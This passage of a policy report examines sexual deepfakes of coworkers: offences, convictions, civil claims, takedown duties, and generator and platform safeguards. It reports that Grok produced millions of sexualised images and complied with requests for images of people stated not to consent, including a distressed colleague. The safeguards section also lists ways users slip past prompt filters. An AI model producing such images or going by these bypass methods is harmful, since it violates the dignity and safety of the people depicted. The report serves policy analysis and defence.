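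These offences are hard to enforce. Police rarely learn of an image that nobody has shared, and they struggle even with public ones. The British broadcaster Narinder Kaur has reported more than 20 sexual fakes of her on X since November 2025. Police have visited her repeatedly, but Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Utterly Degraded'* (2026) reports that they have identified none of the people responsible, who often delete their accounts after she reports them. The creation offence also gives police little help in getting a search warrant, because the ordinary power to obtain one in England covers only offences serious enough for the Crown Court.

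Workplace cases should be easier to investigate than Kaur's, because the suspect is usually a known colleague and a coworker may have seen the picture on the suspect's phone. A law can also be useful even if police enforce it only occasionally. It lets them act on images they find while investigating something else, and it gives managers a clear rule to cite in training.

On balance, the arguments support a minor offence of making the images. A maximum sentence of six months, with a defence for reasonable excuses, fits the harm of an unshared image much better than South Korea's seven years. The Korean maximum is the same whether a man keeps the image to himself or sends it to all of the victim's colleagues, so the law gives him less reason not to share it.

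### The first convictions

James Strahler, a 37-year-old man from Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* (2026), the federal prosecutor's office in Columbus says he harassed at least six women with real and AI-made nude images. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. He made videos that showed one woman having sex with her father and sent them to her coworkers.

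One of Strahler's victims did not suspect him. According to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*, when she told friends about the messages she was getting, Strahler was especially sympathetic and offered to leave his phone on so that she could always reach him. An employer investigating an anonymous fake should be cautious about letting a supportive colleague of the victim sit in on the interviews, because that colleague may be the person who made it.

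404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that Strahler received 15 years. His sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for a fake nude of a colleague, because he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Publishing a digital forgery of an adult carries at most two years.

Other federal cases have followed. In May 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez with posting thousands of sexual deepfakes. The victims allegedly included celebrities, politicians and the defendants' acquaintances, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office announcement, *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. Prosecutors can also use older laws. In Georgia, they charged a New York man with cyberstalking over AI-made nudes, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office announcement,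 *New York man faces federal cyberstalking charge* (2026).

Australia's first conviction under its 2024 federal law is a better guide to sentences because the fakes were the main part of the case. William Yeates, the man who altered the Adelaide graduation photograph, was 18 at the time and had become obsessed with the victim. He posted degrading images and videos of her with offensive captions on X and another site. In October 2026 Judge Anne Barnett sentenced him to two years and three months, but suspended the sentence on condition of three years' good behaviour. The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) reports that she considered the crime particularly serious because material published online could reach a huge audience and stay available indefinitely. In his favour were his youth, guilty plea, remorse, treatment and lack of a record. A first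 offender who posts a fake of one colleague could make many of the same points.

A Queensland court sentenced Antonio Rotondo to two years in prison, which he had already served while awaiting trial, after a jury found him guilty of 17 offences, including stalking and distributing intimate images. He had altered pictures of women and girls, including students at a Brisbane school, and emailed some of the altered images to the school's administration. He told police that making the images was "fun", according to Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026).

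In the case closest to the workplace, a former Pennsylvania state police corporal was sentenced in November 2026 to up to 10 years after pleading guilty to 14 charges related to AI-made child pornography, which he had created on a work computer (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Ex-Pa. state police corporal pleads guilty to creating AI child pornography* (2026)). WPXI's *Pennsylvania state police corporal sentenced for sex crimes, including secretly recording coworkers* (2026), evidently on the same case, reports that a magisterial district judge was among his victims. However, his secret recordings of coworkers were real, and the reported AI charges concerned images of children.

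None of these cases is known to involve a worker making a fake nude of a colleague. The laws are new and victims often tell nobody, so the absence of such a conviction is weak evidence of how often this happens. Employers may also dismiss the worker who made the image, after which the victim may see little point in going to the police.

### Activity on three forums after the new American law

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act reduced how many sexual fakes people posted and requested. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for such material, shut down after losing a service provider. The researchers treated the two events as one because they happened so close together.

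They collected weekly activity from 4chan and two unnamed pornography sites between November 2024 and September 2025. They used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the law. For each section devoted to fakes, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site, weighted so that their combined activity closely matched that of the fakes section before the law. They then measured how far the two diverged afterwards.

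Activity did not fall. On the first site, the fakes section gained an average of 737 posts a week over its estimate, and 111 contributors who had not posted in the previous two months. The second site's "AI-generated" section gained 103 posts a week. 4chan's "Adult Requests" board gained about 3,300, a large increase on its average of roughly 10,000. Two other sections of the second site, "Fakes" and "Celebrities", showed no significant change.

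The researchers also read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, and 86.1% were requests for synthetic sexual images. Requesters often described the victims as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. This is direct evidence that people ask strangers to make fakes of their coworkers, though the researchers did not count coworkers separately.

Some of the increase must have come from users who had lost access to MrDeepfakes, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. That site had about 48,700 posts in seven years, so it averaged around 130 a week. The gain on the first forum alone was more than five times that weekly average.

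The study is much weaker as evidence that the law *caused* an increase, although its results sections present the increase as an effect of the law. Activity on the first site started to rise in March, before the House vote and around the time new British rules for websites took effect. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, which disrupts the comparison at a critical point, and it had so few comparison boards that even the strongest possible result would have been only suggestive. AI image tools were also improving throughout the period, which would have raised activity in the fakes sections more than in the others.

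The study also does not show that criminal penalties cannot deter people, because users had heard of the new law but had not yet seen a court punish anyone for breaking it. The study ended in September 2025, about six months before the first conviction under the Act and before the platforms' removal duty began.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the forums where people exchange tools and advice for making these images, found users who understood that the American Act applies to platforms and to people who share the images, but not to people who only ask for them or teach others to make them. People who only asked or taught carried on. This is an argument for the English approach, under which a man who posts a coworker's photograph on 4chan and asks a stranger to undress her commits an offence as soon as he asks. To find out whether the English law deters people, comparing British users'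 activity before and after February 2026 would be better than studying the American law.

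## Civil claims and removal of the images

Even a successful prosecution may not compensate the depicted worker for her losses or remove every copy of the image from the internet. She can address both problems without waiting for the police or suing her employer. She can sue the people who made and shared the image for money or an injunction, which here means a court order to stop sharing the image and delete it. To get the image offline, she usually asks the service that hosts it to remove it, which is free and quicker than suing.

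### Suing the maker and the people who shared the image

In the United States, the best claims usually come from state laws written for synthetic images. Ding and colleagues count 63 such laws in 44 states, although some of them create crimes or regulate websites and don't let victims sue. California's civil statute covers anyone who creates a sexually explicit fake and intentionally discloses it, or who discloses someone else's fake knowing that the woman shown did not consent. She can claim a sum set by the statute, up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice, without proving how much she lost. That helps a worker who was humiliated but kept her job and salary. The woman in the four-stage example would have no claim under this statute while the fake stayed on the man's device.

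It is unclear whether the federal right to sue created in 2022 covers fakes. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets out both readings. The 2022 law refers to an "intimate visual depiction". Because the TAKE IT DOWN Act has separate offences for intimate visual depictions and digital forgeries, a court could infer that Congress considers them different. But the Act also defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction, which suggests that the 2022 right covers both. The second reading fits the wording better, but a worker who relies on it will have to pay a lawyer to argue for it.

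Where no special statute applies, the woman depicted has to use older claims that fit fakes imperfectly. American privacy law allows people to sue over the publication of private facts, but a fake reveals none. A "false light" claim covers misleading portrayals, but only if they reach the public or a large group, so showing the image to two coworkers would not be enough. Some states, including New York, reject the claim altogether. Defamation requires only one recipient, but that person has to take the image as a statement of fact. If the man tells his two coworkers that he made the picture, he has said nothing false about her. Claims for misuse of a person's likeness generally require that the defendant benefited from it, often commercially. Intentional infliction of emotional distress may be the best of the older claims because it requires neither publicity nor a false statement, but courts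 reserve it for outrageous conduct and severe distress.

Since June 2025, people in Australia have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, including misuse of information about them, even if the information is false.

In 2025 Denmark's government proposed amending the country's copyright law to create a different kind of right. A person could object to anyone making a realistic digital imitation of her face, body or voice available to the public without her consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after her death. The imitation would not have to be sexual, so the right could cover a video like the one of Trooper Pearson kissing a colleague, unless it fell within the exception for satire and parody. The right would not cover an image that the maker kept to himself. It is less clear whether it would cover an image posted in a work chat. Danish copyright law already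 treats a performance to a large group inside a business as public, so a court might take the same view of a post that hundreds of employees can see.

All these claims depend on the worker knowing who made the image, which is easier when the maker is a colleague than when he is an anonymous stranger, and on the maker having money to pay damages. An injunction binds the maker but does not affect copies that strangers hold.

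### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837) would give victims of fake sexual images a clear federal claim. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House of Representatives had still not voted on it in mid-November, when Paris Hilton campaigned for it at the Capitol, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before Congress adjourns.

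The bill would allow the depicted person to sue anyone who, without her consent, knowingly made the image, shared it, asked for and received it, or held it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that she did not consent or recklessly ignored the possibility. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* gives the damages as $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. A court could add punitive damages and legal fees, order the defendant to delete the image and let her sue under a pseudonym. She would have ten years to sue from discovering the image, or from turning 18 if that is later.

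Under this bill, the woman in the example could sue as soon as she learned that the man had made the fake at home. She could not sue the two coworkers just because he showed it to them, but she could sue one who asked for a copy and received it. She might well be able to claim the higher sum, since a fake of a colleague will often be part of harassment. The ten-year time limit is long compared with the limit for defamation, which is one year in England and many American states.

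### Whether these claims reach the employer

The findings in the U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act* mention that harassers use forgeries to interfere with victims' employment, but the Act's four kinds of defendant do not include someone who merely employs the maker. To hold the employer liable, the worker would have to rely on the ordinary rules of vicarious liability, which rarely cover sexual harassment.

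One exception is an employer that shares the picture itself, for example when an owner forwards it to clients. In California, an employer can also become liable by ratifying what the employee did, and courts treat a failure to investigate or discipline him as evidence of ratification. California's statute on synthetic images now also covers people who knowingly facilitate the disclosure or recklessly aid it. If an employer left a fake in its work chat for weeks after a complaint, the victim's lawyer could argue that this provision applies, though that argument is untested.

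The employer might invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from most civil liability for what their users post. In *Delfino v. Agilent Technologies* (2006), a California appeal court held that it protected a company whose employee had sent threats over its network. Section 230 is less clearly a defence to a harassment claim, because that claim concerns the employer's own treatment of its worker.

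In Britain, the House of Lords held in *Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Trust* (2006) that an employer can be vicariously liable under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997. The worker must show that the harassment happened on at least two occasions and was closely connected with the harasser's job. After *Morrison*, that connection is difficult to show when the harasser acted out of personal spite. In both countries, a harassment claim under employment law remains a more direct way to get compensation from an employer.

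### The 48-hour removal duty

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has imposed a removal duty on many online services. The depicted person can ask for removal herself or authorise somebody else to ask for her, such as a lawyer, a friend or her employer. The U.S. Congress listed four things that a request must contain in writing:

1. a physical or electronic signature of the depicted person or her representative;
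2. enough information for the service to find the image, such as a link;
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information about the lack of consent;
4. contact details for her or her representative.

To request removal, she does not have to identify the person who posted the image or prove that it harmed her. She does not need an account with the service either, according to business guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the duty. The FTC also advises services to give each request a tracking number and tell her the outcome.

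Once a service receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies", which the victim does not have to report separately. A second fake with a different pose is not an identical copy, and a cropped version may not be one either. Someone with an image generator can make new fakes faster than the victim can report them.

The removal provisions refer only to an "intimate visual depiction", so it is unclear whether they cover digital forgeries, as it is with the 2022 right to sue. The FTC's guidance treats forgeries as covered, and a service that refused to remove them would risk having the agency test the point in court. Coverage of a crude composite is more doubtful, because it may not count as a digital forgery.

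### Email, private messages and work chat

Under the Act, a "covered platform" is a website, online service or app that "serves the public" and primarily provides a forum for content from its users. A service also qualifies if it regularly publishes or hosts nonconsensual intimate images as part of its business. Congress excluded internet access providers, sites whose operators select most of the content, and email.

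The duty therefore does not cover email. If the man emails the fake to the whole department, the woman cannot use the Act to make the email provider delete it, and her employer will have to remove it from the mailboxes.

The Take It Down Act's definition of a "covered platform" probably includes private messaging services. The definition lists "messages" first among the kinds of user content, there is no exception for encrypted services, and the FTC names messaging platforms in its guidance. Discord's *What is the Take It Down Act (TIDA)?* describes the chat service as a covered platform. However, the image must have been "published" on the platform, and the meaning of that word is as uncertain here as in the criminal offence. The Congressional Research Service notes that at least one federal court, interpreting a different provision, has treated direct messages on Twitter as publishing.

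Workplace chat is the hardest case. A company's workspace is open only to people it admits, which is a good reason to say that it does not serve the public. But the definition applies to the service as a whole, and anyone can sign up for Slack or Teams. A private Facebook group is also closed to outsiders, yet Facebook clearly serves the public. Law firms have not settled the question. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) lists "collaboration tools" among services that the FTC might treat as covered, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) considers messaging and cloud storage covered.

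The companies' procedures suggest that they distinguish between consumer and business chat. Microsoft accepts requests under the TAKE IT DOWN Act for Teams Free, the consumer version, on a help page that does not mention work accounts. Slack recommends that people take concerns to the workspace's primary owner, who has the final say within the workspace and is normally someone at the employer. They can also email Slack, which asks them to explain why the content is unlawful and cite the specific legal provision. Slack's instructions do not mention the Act.

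The better reading is that the 48-hour removal duty does not cover a chat system that a company runs for its own staff, but could cover a commercial service such as Slack. Until a court or the FTC decides, a worker should not count on that deadline for an image in a work chat. Her employer can delete the post immediately, so she mainly needs to ask the service to remove it if the employer refuses or if the person who controls the workspace made the image. She should first make sure that someone has preserved evidence of the post, because Slack tells the author when it removes content and gives the reason.

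An employer can be a covered platform too. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, advises businesses to check whether they meet the definition if they run customer-facing platforms where users post content. A dating app or a video-sharing company would owe the duty to everyone depicted on its public service, including its own staff.

### Enforcement by the FTC

The Act gives the depicted person no express right to sue a service that ignores her request. She can complain to the FTC through a website that the agency opened when the duty began. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, gives instructions for people whose images are still up 48 hours after their request. A service that breaks the rules may have to pay up to $53,088 per violation, but this money does not compensate her.

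The FTC's public enforcement has so far consisted of letters. Shortly before the deadline, the FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Discord, Reddit and X, to remind them of the duty. Slack's owner, Salesforce, was not among them, but that is little evidence that the law does not cover Slack. The FTC then warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools, because they appeared to have no process for requesting removal. These warning letters refer to "potential violations" and make no final finding. By early December 2026, the FTC did not appear to have sued any service for missing the deadline.

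If sued, the service may argue that Section 230 protects it. Congress did not say how the two laws fit together, so a court would have to decide whether the removal law, which is newer, overrides Section 230. Accepting the service's argument in full would likely make the removal duty almost useless.

### Removal powers in Britain, the European Union and Australia

Australia has the strongest system for an individual victim. She can complain to the eSafety Commissioner, who can order a service, its hosting provider or the person who posted the image to remove it, normally within 24 hours. The law covers altered images and applies to email, instant messaging and chat services. An image counts as posted once one other user can see it. An Australian worker can therefore ask a public authority to act on a fake image in a work chat, while it is unclear whether an American worker can.

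The commissioner can also take individuals to court. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered Antonio Rotondo, the man later sentenced in Queensland, to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of Australian women. As in America, this penalty goes to the government.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to take illegal content down swiftly once they know about it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro observe that these duties depend on existing criminal law, whereas the American Act creates both an offence and a removal process. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can impose heavy fines on a service with poor systems, but it does not decide individual complaints. In February 2026 the government announced plans for a 48-hour limit similar to the American one. The British Act explicitly exempts email and internal business tools, including workplace chat, that are open only to a closed group such as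 employees. A British worker must therefore rely on her employer to remove the images from these systems.

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a hosting service of illegal content, and the service must decide in a timely and careful way, though the act sets no fixed number of hours. The duty to accept notices extends beyond public platforms. Slack, for example, lets workspace members in the EU report illegal content directly from a message and sends them a confirmation and an update. By June 2027, the directive on violence against women will also require member states to provide for prompt removal of publicly accessible fakes.

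| Jurisdiction | Time limit | Who can act against the service | Email and work chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48 hours from a valid request | FTC | Email excluded; work chat unsettled |
| Great Britain | "Swiftly" once the service knows | Ofcom | Email and internal business tools excluded |
| European Union | Timely decision, no fixed limit | National regulators; the Commission for the largest platforms | Hosting services covered; Slack accepts reports |
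| Australia | Normally 24 hours from an official notice | eSafety Commissioner | Services for both covered |

### Whether reports work

The best experiment on reporting predates the American duty to remove such images. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

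The study was small and covered one platform, but a difference of 25 to 0 is not due to chance. The most likely cause is that a service that ignores a copyright notice can lose its legal protection and owe the copyright owner damages, whereas in 2024 X faced very few consequences for ignoring a report of nudity. Hindi (2026), writing for the University of Michigan, where some of the researchers work, draws the same conclusion about legal pressure in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*.

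Copyright is still useful to a depicted worker, though only the copyright owner or an agent can send a takedown notice. She usually owns the copyright in a selfie. Her employer may own the copyright in a staff portrait, and if so, it can send a notice about a fake made from that portrait. The argument for infringement is strongest if the fake retains the portrait's face, lighting and background.

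The results are weak evidence about X today. In *US Take It Down Act*, X now promises removal within 48 hours of a valid report and accepts reports from people without an account. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test since May 2026, so it is unclear whether X keeps that promise. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* compared the reporting forms and found some awkward. On Instagram, a small note at the bottom of the screen led to a form outside the app. Meta told Indicator that it had already been compliant for several months, but its statement alone doesn't establish this.

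A new audit should repeat the comparison and add requests under the Act. Researchers would need volunteers willing to have fakes of themselves posted, because only the depicted person or her representative can make a valid request. Platforms could provide much of the evidence more easily by publishing how many requests they receive, how many they accept and how long they take, as Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges.

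### False requests

Fast removal helps victims, but people can also abuse it by making false requests. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, the law professor Jess Miers calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's incentives support her concern. A service that removes an image in good faith is protected from liability even if the image turns out to be lawful, but, as Ogletree Deakins notes, a service that refuses a request has no such protection. The firm therefore advises platforms to lean towards early removal. The Act also gives the person who posted the image no right to contest the decision and sets no specific penalty for a false request.

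If an office worker legally sells nude pictures of herself online, a hostile colleague could pretend to be her or her representative and ask the site to take the pictures down. The request needs only a signature, a link, a short statement and an email address, and she could lose income while she proves who she is. ZwillGen explains that it is unclear how much a service must check, since a request may be "valid" as soon as it is complete or only if the image really is nonconsensual.

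Supporters reply that slow removal does greater and less reversible harm. The Techdirt article describes victims' fear that people who look them up online, including those who could affect their careers, will find the images. A service can restore a lawful picture the next week, but a worker cannot make an employer forget a fake it found while deciding whether to hire her. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* accepts that people will abuse removal systems and argues that services should limit the damage by designing them carefully and being more open about their decisions. The Act allows this. Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026), for example, promises human review of reported cases and a way to appeal.

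Little evidence exists on how common false requests are. When Microsoft began accepting reports of intimate images about a decade ago, it received 537 requests in six months and granted 338, or 63%. Windows Central's *Here's how Microsoft's crackdown on 'revenge porn' is going so far* reports that it refused the rest largely because they did not concern nonconsensual pornography. Those refusals suggest confusion more than malice, but they also show why somebody should look at an image before removing it.

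The reply is the stronger argument for sexual images of private individuals, because removing one by mistake seldom suppresses anything the public needs to see. The objection has more force for satire and news, and for people who make a living from lawful sexual images. Congress could address much of the objection by penalising knowingly false removal requests and giving posters a quick appeal, while keeping the 48-hour limit.

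## Safeguards in image generators and on platforms

Removal duties help only after an image is online and somebody has reported it, but technical safeguards can act earlier. In the four-stage example, the tool the worker uses at home could refuse to make the picture, and a website could block it when he tries to post it publicly. No safeguard applies when he shows it to two coworkers on his phone, because the picture does not pass through any service.

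### Safeguards inside the image generator

A developer can first remove pictures of naked bodies from the training data, since a model learns from them what naked bodies look like. This makes the model worse at depicting nudity but still capable of it, because it can combine things it has learned separately. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still produce sexual images of children after their developers had filtered the data. If the developer publishes the model's files, anyone can also train it further on the kind of pictures the developer removed.

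The next safeguard is a filter that reads the user's request, and ideally checks the uploaded photograph, before the model generates an image. It stops blunt requests but tends to miss those that use an innocent word with a second meaning, divide the change into small steps, or put the sexual element in a second picture. In Fontana and colleagues' study of Grok, 28.4% of the confirmed cases involved a particular costume, which the user typically supplied as a picture for Grok to copy onto the target. The text of such a request may contain nothing sexual, so the researchers argue that a filter has to consider the whole conversation, including every image in it.

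The provider can also check the finished picture before showing it to the user. A nudity detector works regardless of how the user phrased the request, but it will usually allow a bikini, a sheer dress or a sexual pose. A stricter detector starts to block swimwear catalogues and medical pictures. A better check would compare the result with the uploaded photograph to determine whether the edit has sexualised the person.

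Finally, the provider can restrict edits of real people, for example by refusing to make the clothes in an uploaded photograph more revealing. This is the most promising of the four safeguards because the provider doesn't have to guess the user's motive. But it also blocks people who want to see themselves in a swimsuit before buying it, since the provider cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has agreed to the edit. The software must also recognise that the photograph shows a real person, which even the researchers who labelled Grok's pictures sometimes found difficult.

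The last three safeguards work only while the provider runs the model. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave the filters out.

### Grok from December 2025

Grok showed what can happen when a very popular service has weak controls. Its maker, xAI, let X users generate pictures through the public @Grok account in March 2025 and edit them about a month later. In July it introduced Grok Imagine, a new model that better preserved a person's face. On 23 and 24 December, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures on X, including other people's. This chronology comes from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). xAI told the commissioner that it began investigating sexual images on 28 December.

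Three days later, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

Four groups estimated how many of the images were sexual:

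- Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and had an AI model describe them. In 53%, someone was wearing minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini.
- Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They put the share at 41% or more, which amounts to 1.8 million images of women.
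- The Center for Countering Digital Hate classified 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images as sexualised, or 65%. It applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, which gives about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, or roughly 23,000 in the total.
- The researcher Genevieve Oh followed the account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, 85% of its output. Five leading deepfake websites averaged 79 an hour over the same period, as Fortune (2026) reported.

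The shares differ largely because the groups counted different things. The Center included men and anyone in swimwear, while the journalists counted only women and meant their estimate to be conservative. None of the groups could check consent, so the totals may include people who edited their own photographs. One woman may also appear in hundreds of images. The totals are therefore good evidence of the scale of sexualised output, but they do not show how many victims there were.

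### What xAI changed

On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok on its platform to paying users. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and DW reported that this applied to paying users too. According to SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, X also blocked users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such pictures are illegal.

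The share of sampled images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen to nearly 10% by 13–14 January, according to a follow-up by Bouchaud's organisation, AI Forensics, cited by the Canadian commissioner. Most of that fall came before X announced the rule on clothing, so the restriction to paying users, or unannounced changes, probably explain more of it than the rule does.

The new rules left two large gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. A man who wanted such an image of a colleague for a work chat could make it there instead of in a public thread on X.

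Reuters tested the private chatbot shortly afterwards. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, but not for full nudity or sex acts. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. With samples this small, the drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance.

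A reporter in London asked Grok to alter a picture of a man to show him in a bikini. The reporter said he planned to share the result around the office as a joke, and that the man was a shy colleague who would not want it made. Grok made the picture. It made more after the reporter said that the colleague had been abused as a child and, later, that he was crying.

These results weaken xAI's explanation to the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately got round its safeguards. Some users certainly had, but the Reuters reporters did not disguise their requests and often told Grok that the person had not consented.

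Later measurements cannot show whether Grok kept improving, because Fontana and colleagues, who found a 3% rate in February and March, had no earlier data of their own and used a narrower definition than the January studies. Their data do suggest that X could prevent many cases by suspending each account after its first. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 accounts, so this would have prevented 687 of them, or 45%, unless the users had opened new accounts. By then, only paying subscribers could edit images through the Grok account, which should make returning harder.

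Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. That month the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that xAI and X now had several layers of safeguards but had not shown that they worked. X had removed 126 posts after Canadian users reported them, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images in its separate app and website.

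The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until xAI showed that its safeguards prevented sexualised deepfakes. xAI refused but agreed to provide quarterly reports and independent audits, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. The audits could produce much better evidence than anything published so far if the auditors test the private app as well as the public account.

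In November 2026, in response to new lawsuits by two American states, X said that it had designed Grok Imagine's protections to reject all requests for "explicit images of minors or real people" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). "Explicit" is a narrower term than "revealing clothing", which the January announcement referred to, so the protections described in November might not cover a picture of a colleague in a bikini.

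### Company policies and how well they hold

By the end of 2025, xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited depicting people's likenesses in a pornographic manner, so Grok's failures were not due to a missing rule. OpenAI banned non-consensual intimate content and the use of realistic likenesses without consent in ways that could mislead people about what is authentic. Google prohibited using its generative tools to facilitate non-consensual intimate imagery. Microsoft banned making or sharing intimate images of someone without permission, including images that software had created or altered. Meta prohibited sharing such images on its platforms and advertising nudification tools there. Anthropic, whose Claude models mainly produced text and code, banned sexually explicit content generally.

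Most of these rules, like the legal definitions, may not cover a picture of a colleague in a bikini, because it is not necessarily "intimate" or "pornographic". Grok could therefore comply with most of the Reuters requests without clearly breaking xAI's written policy.

Reuters also sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This is the best published comparison of the major chatbots, but it is stronger evidence against Grok than in favour of its rivals. The reporters often stated that the person had not consented, which makes a request easy to recognise and refuse, and a real harasser would probably leave that out. Ding and colleagues note that WIRED had reported people using ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis. A fairer test of the rivals would use ordinary requests that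 don't mention consent, repeat them every few months, and include the image editors built into office software.

### App stores, search engines, advertisers and model hosts

If a chatbot refuses a worker's request, he can look for a nudification tool instead. How easily he finds one depends on companies that do not make images. Ding and colleagues identify 11 kinds of technology that contribute to synthetic intimate images. Training data, models and the apps built on them are used to create the images. Other services distribute the images, help people find the tools, keep the tools running or handle payments.

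App stores are an obvious place to intervene. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in pictures or put them in minimal clothing. The apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times. Many of those downloads must have been for harmless uses, so the total is a poor measure of the number of fakes. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. In April 2026 NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store, so stores can put pressure on large providers as well as obscure developers.

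Search engines and advertisements bring people to websites that no app store controls. In one audit of Google, Yahoo and Bing, every search for one of three common terms for nudification tools returned at least one link leading to such a tool in the first 20 results. Journalists have documented thousands of advertisements for the tools on Instagram. The analysis firm Graphika counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 providers in September 2023. Search engines can demote these sites and social networks can reject their advertisements, but the operators can change names and addresses, and neither measure affects people who already have a link.

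The tools also rely on a few large suppliers. The news site Indicator examined 85 nudification websites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. These companies could disrupt many sites at once. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies to cut off sellers.

Model-hosting sites let people share AI models and add-on files that adapt a model to a style, an act or a particular person. Civitai, one of the largest, banned models of real people's likenesses in spring 2025. *It Takes a Forum* treats that policy as evidence that hosts can act effectively. However, 404 Media found that users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of the models to another host, Hugging Face, so at least part of the ban's effect was to move them.

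Even a complete ban on such files would protect celebrities more than coworkers. The forum study found 156 add-on files on 4chan that targeted 141 famous women. Nobody is likely to have published a file for an ordinary employee, and someone who wants to make a fake nude image of her does not need one, because commercial tools work from a single photograph.

### Matching known images

Once an image exists, platforms can stop people from uploading it again by comparing hashes. Because ordinary hashes miss edited copies, platforms use a *perceptual* hash, which changes only slightly when the picture does. A simple version works like this:

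1. The program shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares.
2. It calculates the average brightness of the 64 squares.
3. It writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others, which produces a code of 64 digits.
4. To compare two pictures, it counts the places where their codes differ. Two copies of one picture might differ in three places. Two unrelated pictures usually differ in about half of them.

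Real systems work on the same principle, with longer codes and more careful calculations. StopNCII, a free service run by SWGfL, lets an adult compute the hash on her own device and sends only that code to participating companies. She doesn't have to show the picture to anyone, and the companies can look for copies she hasn't found.

A newly generated image is not detected because its code is not on the list. If the man in the example makes a second fake with a different pose and background, the light and dark areas fall in different places, and the new code is no more like the first than an unrelated photograph's would be. A platform could accept looser matches, but it would then block innocent pictures too. If a fake changes only the clothes in the original staff portrait, its code may be so close to the portrait's that a platform looking for the fake would also flag the portrait.

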